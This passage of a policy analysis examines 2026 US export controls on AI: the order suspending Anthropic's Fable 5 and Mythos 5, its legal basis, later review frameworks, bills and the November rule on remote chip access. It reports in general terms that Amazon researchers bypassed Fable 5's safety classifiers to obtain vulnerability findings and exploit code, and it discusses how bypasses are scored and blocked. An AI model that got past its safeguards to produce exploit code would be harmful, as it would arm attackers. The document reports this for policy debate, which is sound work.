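The further check is usually a request for proof of identity, which reduces honest customers' privacy. A photo ID and a live image of a face tie a person's legal name to an account that may hold medical questions, unpublished work or political opinions. If someone steals the records, the customer can't change their face as they could a password.

The checks also shut out some adults who have no current passport or identity card, and some whose document comes from a country they left years ago that is not on the list. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because resellers exploited these routes most. Students, independent researchers and new companies therefore face more scrutiny, and they are often the least able to pay the full price or show a long business record.

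The checks also harm people who never wanted an account. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists identity brokers among the suppliers. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete verification in person for someone else's account. Brokers earlier did something similar with Worldcoin, a project that gave people a digital identity in return for an iris scan. They obtained scans in Cambodia and Kenya that sold for under $30. Anyone who has a photograph of someone's face and their documents can reuse them to open a bank account or apply for a loan, and the person pictured may be held responsible.

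Anthropic limits these drawbacks by asking only some users for identification, but this misses some people. Qian acknowledges still being able to use Claude in mainland China, through a VPN server in Singapore, without triggering the identity check.

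## The US order of June 2026 and the approved lists that followed

The order that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 depended on users' nationality, which the company could not check for most of them. Even a driving licence would not have proved nationality, because foreigners living in the United States can hold one.

Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had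 fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on the Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and did not explain the national security concern in detail. Within hours Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, while its other models kept working.

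On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt anyone for Fable 5. For the next four days, selected organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, but no customer could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

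The government lifted the controls on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then a set of American organisations were using Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners, including the foreign ones.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

A US agency that wants to change its rules normally publishes a proposal and invites comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, can skip these steps by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for particular exports and takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

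Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models. The deemed-export rule extended this requirement to foreign staff inside the United States, such as an Indian citizen on a work visa at Anthropic's offices. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents, so a colleague with a green card could carry on working.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American laboratories from using their laboratories' best models. They cite figures showing that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. But many people born abroad have become citizens or permanent residents, so the share affected must be smaller. Rozenshtein points out that those affected could still have included people Anthropic needed to repair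 the fault that worried the government.

The law firm Mayer Brown says the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

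Neither fits easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to Canadians as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the government's fear a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented.

The difficulty with the statute is that it defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for building or using cyberattack equipment and software might count as technology, because US rules already control some of those items. On that reading, though, the government would be controlling only certain answers the model gives, whereas the letter restricted every use of the model.

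### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 never receives the model's weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Companies across the industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Yet the letter treated API access as a controlled "release".

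Congress also seems to have thought that existing law did not give BIS power over remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS lacked the power. It is reasonable evidence, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

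The government's best reply is that the model's answers may themselves contain controlled information. If a model writes working attack code for someone in Moscow, such information may have crossed a border. The advisory opinions don't cover that case because they are based on the assumption that no technology is transferred. Most conversations with Fable 5, however, contain nothing of the kind. Rozenshtein argues that to justify stopping all of them, the government would have to show that it could not trust Anthropic's safeguards to catch the dangerous ones. The legal question therefore depends partly on how reliable those safeguards are, which the two sides also disputed.

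A court nearly had to consider these issues after Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds the argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud. The case was a useful test because some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada, whom the order would have barred even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

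Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question. BIS could send a similar letter to another company, which would have no ruling to rely on.

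### What the safeguards let through

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's side in public. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said Anthropic refused because it put keeping a consumer product on sale ahead of safety, and that the government then imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

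Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Over the next two weeks it ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

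If these results are right, the order did little to keep this particular capability from anyone, since foreign users could get it elsewhere and Kimi's weights were free to download. The tests came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from them, but it named the models, so Amazon and the government, which both had the report, could have repeated the tests and objected. Neither seems to have published a contrary result. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department itself, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

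The comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and an official could reasonably worry about what a more determined attacker might obtain by building on their method. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A bypass can therefore get some of these requests answered without giving access to dangerous abilities, and Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in that category. The worst kind of bypass, which it calls universal, would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers, some of them working for the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and no universal bypass had come to light by the end of June.

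The two sides had no common scale for judging how bad a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily others could find the method

Going by Anthropic's evidence, the June finding would score very low on the first. An agreed scale would have required the government to specify which of these it was worried about, though it would not have ended the argument.

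Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and to the safeguards, share reports of misuse faster, and provide staff and computing power for government testing.

The repair had nothing to do with nationality. It changed what the model would do for every user, and foreign users regained access on 1 July with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the concern about foreign nationals. Under the original order, an American criminal who knew the technique could have kept using Fable 5, but a nurse in Lisbon could not. Export law let the government act quickly, but it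 works by distinguishing between people and places, which made it poorly suited to a fault in the software.

### What competitors made of it

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download, change and sell it. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai promised borderless access, meaning any company could run the model on its own hardware. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

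Graylin and Rosenwasser see all three as responses to the American order, but the order could have affected only their timing and advertising, because nobody trains and prepares a large model in a day or two. They also cite figures from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose there from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. The order can explain little of that rise, because it had been in force for less than three weeks.

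The claim that customers learned something from the episode is easier to defend. A business in São Paulo that had built a product on Fable 5 lost the model on a Friday evening, without notice and with no way to qualify for access. That business would be sensible to keep a second model ready, and a downloaded model is the only kind that no government can withdraw. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models for this reason. Nobody seems to have measured how many took the advice.

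### Project Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 preview

Anthropic restricted access to its strongest cybersecurity model before the US government intervened. It announced Mythos Preview in April and offered it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find weaknesses in important software before attackers did. A later expansion brought in the Canadian government and extended to more than fifteen countries.

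At that stage Anthropic chose the members. The letter of 26 June gave the government a say, because a partner could use Mythos 5 again only if the exemption covered that partner. The first group were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Such a list makes sense in an emergency, since a power company gains more from finding its own weaknesses than most customers would. But the foreign partners that Anthropic had already vetted had to wait, and the government published no criteria showing what they lacked.

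OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar stage without an export order. OpenAI showed the model to the government before its launch on 26 June, the same day as the second Anthropic letter. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model first to a small group of trusted partners and gave officials the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

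OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step, and it lasted less than two weeks. The government used no formal power over the launch, but two weeks earlier, according to Sacks' account of the Anthropic dispute, it had shown what it could do to a company that refused a request. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought a cautious launch was wise, because it feared a similar letter, or both.

### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

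On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which was meant to make such reviews routine. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order provides for voluntary cooperation with developers, and under one clause it cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

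The review begins with a classified test of a model's hacking ability. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the test and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Fortune (2026) reported that the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

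A participating developer then gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed the government 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The length matters to developers because a rival may release a better model in the meantime.

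The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official replied that the White House does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

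Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. During the review the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Several officials take part in the decision, so no single office is responsible for it.

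The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on the Amazon tasks, would therefore be excluded even if an American company had made it. A review before release would arguably matter more for an open model, because the developer can't take the weights back afterwards.

The test is secret for good reason, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. The identities of trusted partners may also deserve some protection, because a hacker who wants Mythos could attack an organisation that has it. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners. A hospital network or foreign government that would like early access cannot find out whether it is eligible or whom to ask. Smaller developers similarly complain that they can't tell whether a model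 they are building will be covered.

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the controls on Anthropic had been a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Asked whether there would be public, industry-wide rules, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). But three weeks later the White House withheld the framework, and it does not appear to have released the text since.

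### Where the rules stood in December

On 29 September the White House announced a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice-president presented the accord as evidence that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

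In early December, the companies and a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form a safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord covers how a company supervises its own models, so it doesn't settle who may use them or when the government may stop a release.

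Congress has not settled how to regulate frontier AI models either. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, as did the AI Kill Switch Act, which followed on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) said the FRONTIER Act could become the first comprehensive federal framework for such models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators discussed a draft in September that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

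The AI Kill Switch Act would mainly require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. That power is the more important part of the bill, because Anthropic already had the technical ability when it switched off two models in an evening.

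By December three other bills had more detailed plans, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare:

| Bill | Main powers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers keep a means of shutdown; Homeland Security can order its use in some emergencies | Introduced in July; no sign of a vote |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator can block dangerous models; independent organisations check them; no binding federal safety standards | In the House; the original Republican sponsor has not formally joined |
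| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate by a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside companies; the Commerce Secretary can block releases and issue emergency halting orders | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |

None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which may improve the chances of the bills they lead, although the president can veto them.

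### How Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2

The newest version of Mythos is still available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted, but they now get access through a standing application process. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams apply to the Cyber Verification Program and life scientists to the Life Sciences Verification Program. Life scientists are vetted because the model's knowledge of biology could also help someone make a weapon. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas.

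Approved customers pay $8 per million tokens (words and word fragments) they send and $40 per million they receive. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Some security customers who already had zero-storage agreements with Anthropic can keep them for now, and the company plans a system that would run its safety checks on data the customer holds.

Unlike with Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic does not mention any need for the government to approve individual customers. The government may still have reviewed the model before release under the unpublished framework. Applicants know where to apply, unlike those who want to become trusted partners of the government.

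### Emergency powers and the charge of licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the letter, the GPT-5.6 preview and the August framework together amount to licensing, even though the executive order disclaims it. Lutnick gave the argument some support when the controls ended, saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Hashim and colleagues likewise describe the licensing in the MONITOR Act as a formal version of what the administration already does.

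Legally, it falls short of licensing, because no rule requires a developer to get permission before a launch. The only public evidence of pressure is one compulsory order, which lasted 18 days, and one request, which delayed a launch by 12 days. But companies can take account of a power even if the government rarely uses it. A developer that has invested heavily in a new model has good reason to accept a two-week delay if refusing might lead to a worldwide shutdown.

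The think tank also fears political abuse, such as an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. No one has shown that this has happened, but there was reason to doubt the motives behind the June order. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Officials may have acted only from caution, but they published no standard, so outsiders cannot check whether they treated Anthropic as they would have treated its rivals.

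The case for letting the government restrict a model quickly is still strong. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal bypass and the method had appeared on a public forum that evening, attackers could have been using the model within the hour, whereas ordinary rule-making takes months. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that the government should be able to act in such a case. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic supported government power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for much the same in an essay that month, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

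They dispute how the government should use the power, particularly after the first few hours. Urgency can justify sending a letter before holding a hearing, but the letter should still give reasons, because the company has to know what is wrong before it can fix it. Urgency also doesn't explain why an order should have no expiry date. The think tank wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override a restriction.

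Access to the courts would be enough only with a timetable. Legion sued on the eleventh day of the shutdown, and the government ended the shutdown a week later, before any ruling. A government could avoid review indefinitely by keeping its orders short, and customers would still lose weeks of work each time. Either a judge would have to examine each order within days, or the order would have to lapse unless officials justified renewing it.

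The government also had more precise options. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put a published control in a temporary category of its export list, so every developer would know what kind of ability causes concern. Officials could also have kept Fable 5 available while asking for a change to its classifiers, which was the eventual remedy. According to Sacks, they did first ask for a fix. If Anthropic refused, it has some responsibility for what followed, but a binding order to repair the safeguards would have been a smaller step than one that excluded every foreigner.

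*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) finds that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who may use one, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Hashim and colleagues object that this is too slow for such a fast-changing field. During that time, the Secretary could also have clear legal authority to stop a model but few settled standards for deciding when to do it.

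## Export licences for remote access to computing and models

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced American AI chips could rent them from a data centre in another country. The United States now tries to prevent this by making data centre operators responsible for whom they serve. The June letter to Anthropic barred one developer from serving certain customers, while the November rule requires operators around the world that use the chips to get a licence from Washington to serve certain customers on a large scale. The rule is the closest thing in current law to a licensed national gateway, although these operators have competitors and their licences come from a foreign government.

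### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a broader approach in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips with few limits. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Iran, could expect export licences to be refused. Every other country was in a middle tier that capped the computing power it could import.

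A company could build beyond the cap if the US government had vetted it in advance as a "validated end user". *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes two versions of this status. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one universal authorisation to build data centres anywhere except in embargoed countries. Companies from elsewhere had to seek a national authorisation for each country. Both kinds came with quotas and strict security standards, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

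The rule also required a licence to send the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 computational operations. It did not cover open-weight models or API access.

Chip companies and some allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The replacement took another 18 months. During that time, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure whether parts of the old rule that repeated earlier guidance still applied. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the old rule, including the export category created for model weights. Nobody had to comply with the tiers, so there is no record of how well they would have worked.

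### Identifying the customers of American clouds

Another proposal, made by the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required cloud companies in the United States to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and find out who ultimately owned each account. Their foreign resellers would have had to do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

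Donald Trump ordered the customer identification duty at the end of his first term, and Joe Biden added the reports on AI training in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office in January 2025. The department does not appear to have finished the rule, so American cloud companies still have no general duty of this kind.

The identity checks would have mostly burdened ordinary customers, because a cloud company would have had to collect documents from every foreign start-up and university to find the few customers that worried the government. But without such checks, a company that hides its ownership can rent chips in Virginia as easily as in Singapore.

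### The Remote Access Security Act

The 2018 Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports of controlled items, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would extend that power to remote access. An official summary, reproduced in CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act*, describes remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, including the internet.

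The bill would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items, but BIS would still have to decide which items, customers and uses required a licence. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as prohibiting such access without a licence, which makes it sound more immediate than it would probably be.

The bill could apply to models as well as chips, since foreigners can also use a model on an American server through a network. It would give BIS a much clearer basis for restricting API access than the law it relied on in June. But BIS would first have to place the model itself under export controls, and it has just removed its category for model weights.

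The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and all the opponents were Republicans. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) notes that the bill authorises no new funding, although it would greatly increase what BIS could be asked to police. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025.

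Despite broad support, the House bill has not passed the Senate. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it with the Senate Banking Committee in August, and it does not appear to have become law since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### The rule of November 2026

Without waiting for Congress, the administration announced an interim final rule in mid-November. The rule took effect on 19 November and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, because an executive order has replaced the older term.

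Under BIS's advisory opinions, which had complicated the June letter, renting out computing power also did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Singapore could therefore let a Chinese company use chips that required a licence for export to China.

BIS has kept part of that position. The new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chip rather than treating the rental itself as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a restricted customer. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not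 asking.

If a data centre that already has its chips takes on a restricted customer, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats this as a new transfer under the rule's text. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. They still need one if the chip is built into a foreign-made server. Morrison Foerster notes that the exemption US export law often gives foreign products with only a small share of American parts does not apply here.

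The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it seems not to apply to chips that an American company buys and uses in data centres inside the United States. The customer-identification proposal would have covered those data centres.

### How much computing power counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, has a TPP of 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer are needed.

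This threshold is low compared with what training a frontier model requires. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used as its limit. A Chinese laboratory could not train a leading model with the computing power a single data centre can provide without a licence, but it could run smaller experiments there or run a finished model for customers.

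An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's work between buildings, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a single facility would. A customer that rents 700 chips from each of five unconnected companies may still stay below the threshold. That customer would struggle to train one large model across all five, but could easily use the chips to answer users' questions.

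It is less clear how the threshold applies to a data centre with many small Chinese customers. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the same test in terms of "companies". If BIS counts all restricted customers together, an operator renting 20 chips to each of 40 Chinese start-ups would need a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and how computing power is counted towards it important points for companies to raise in their comments.

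### A data centre in Malaysia

A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China.

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a local software firm wants to rent 1,000 H100s from it. The firm has a Malaysian registration, staff and bank account, but a holding company in Singapore owns it, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company, so the ultimate parent is Chinese. The chips total 15.8 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so the data centre operator needs a licence. BIS will consider the application on its merits.

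Changing one detail at a time shows what decides the matter:

| Customer of the Malaysian data centre | H100s rented | Licence needed to serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of the Shenzhen company | 1,000 | Yes |
| The same subsidiary | 500 | No, unless other restricted customers count towards the threshold |
| The same subsidiary, in two linked data centres | 500 in each | Yes |
| The same subsidiary, for recommending products in an online shop | 1,000 | No |
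| A Malaysian bank with a Malaysian parent | 1,000 | No |

If the subsidiary was already renting the 1,000 chips before the rule came out, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Without one, it must stop renting them out or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect the operator's supply of new chips more than its existing service, perhaps because it bought its present chips lawfully. This is still a serious threat, since a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

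The exemption for online shops covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a user sees. BIS considers them a smaller danger to national security. But the chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so the operator may have to rely on the customer's own account of what they are doing.

The parent test is also harder to apply than the example suggests. An operator has to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control, and will run into the same nominee shareholders and incomplete registers that Anthropic faces with its own ownership rule. But a customer that wants 1,000 chips has to negotiate a large contract, so a data centre operator can spend weeks checking that customer, whereas a company selling chatbot accounts may have millions of accounts to check.

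### The five added countries

A separate part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

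The Malaysian operator would therefore need a licence for its next shipment of chips even if every customer were Malaysian. An American company with a data centre next door would not, provided BIS receives the required reports. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these are due monthly. The American company is exempt only from the licence for the destination. If it rented 1,000 chips to the Shenzhen company's subsidiary, the customer rule would apply to it too.

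A practical reason for the exemption is that US authorities can investigate an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in five growing markets. All five countries had been in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the administration has restored a licence requirement for some of the countries affected by the rule it abandoned.

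BIS says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion of export controls, and it could respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send them. Malaysia's government, for example, now has a reason to check who the country's data centres serve, and might find that easier if fewer companies were allowed to import the chips. The rule does not require governments to limit the number of importers, but it creates some of the pressure that could lead a state to license a national operator.

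The rule also restricts companies that design their own chips. Factories that make or package advanced chips for other firms must presume that certain designs are for data centres, and designers from restricted countries now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### Computing power, not API access

The November rule controls computing power. An engineer at the Shenzhen company who asks a chatbot to correct some code is using a model, and the rule contains no licence requirement for models as such. Wiley Rein says the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on remote access but does not, on its face, completely reverse it. Ordinary API access therefore seems to remain outside the published controls.

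It is harder to say whether the rule covers a very large API customer abroad. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a restricted company, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. If the Shenzhen company sent so many requests to a model in Malaysia that answering them occupied 1,000 H100s all day, BIS could argue that the company had indirect access to those chips. The company could reply that it had bought answers and never controlled a chip. The rule's opening explanation doesn't settle the point, but BIS could do so in a sentence when it responds to comments.

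The operator of a national AI gateway would need to consider the November rule if it rented American chips to run an open-weight model for the country's citizens. If it only forwarded requests to a model in the United States, it would mainly need the developer's consent, at least until BIS sent another letter like the one in June.

### Megaspeed and the enforcement record

Suspicions about Megaspeed International, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, were already public when the rule came out. In *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

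These are different accusations. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal well before November. Under BIS's opinions, a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia could lawfully let Chinese companies use its chips if it had obtained them lawfully. Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so BIS may argue that some of them already broke the law. An operator that had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong defence.

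Billions of dollars' worth of business can also depend on who owns Megaspeed. In news reports published on the same day, Stan calls it a Singapore company and Johnson calls it a Chinese one. If its ultimate parent were in China, suppliers would have needed a licence to sell it the chips in the first place, under controls older than the November rule.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, but the company reinstated him on the 23rd, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence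 of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

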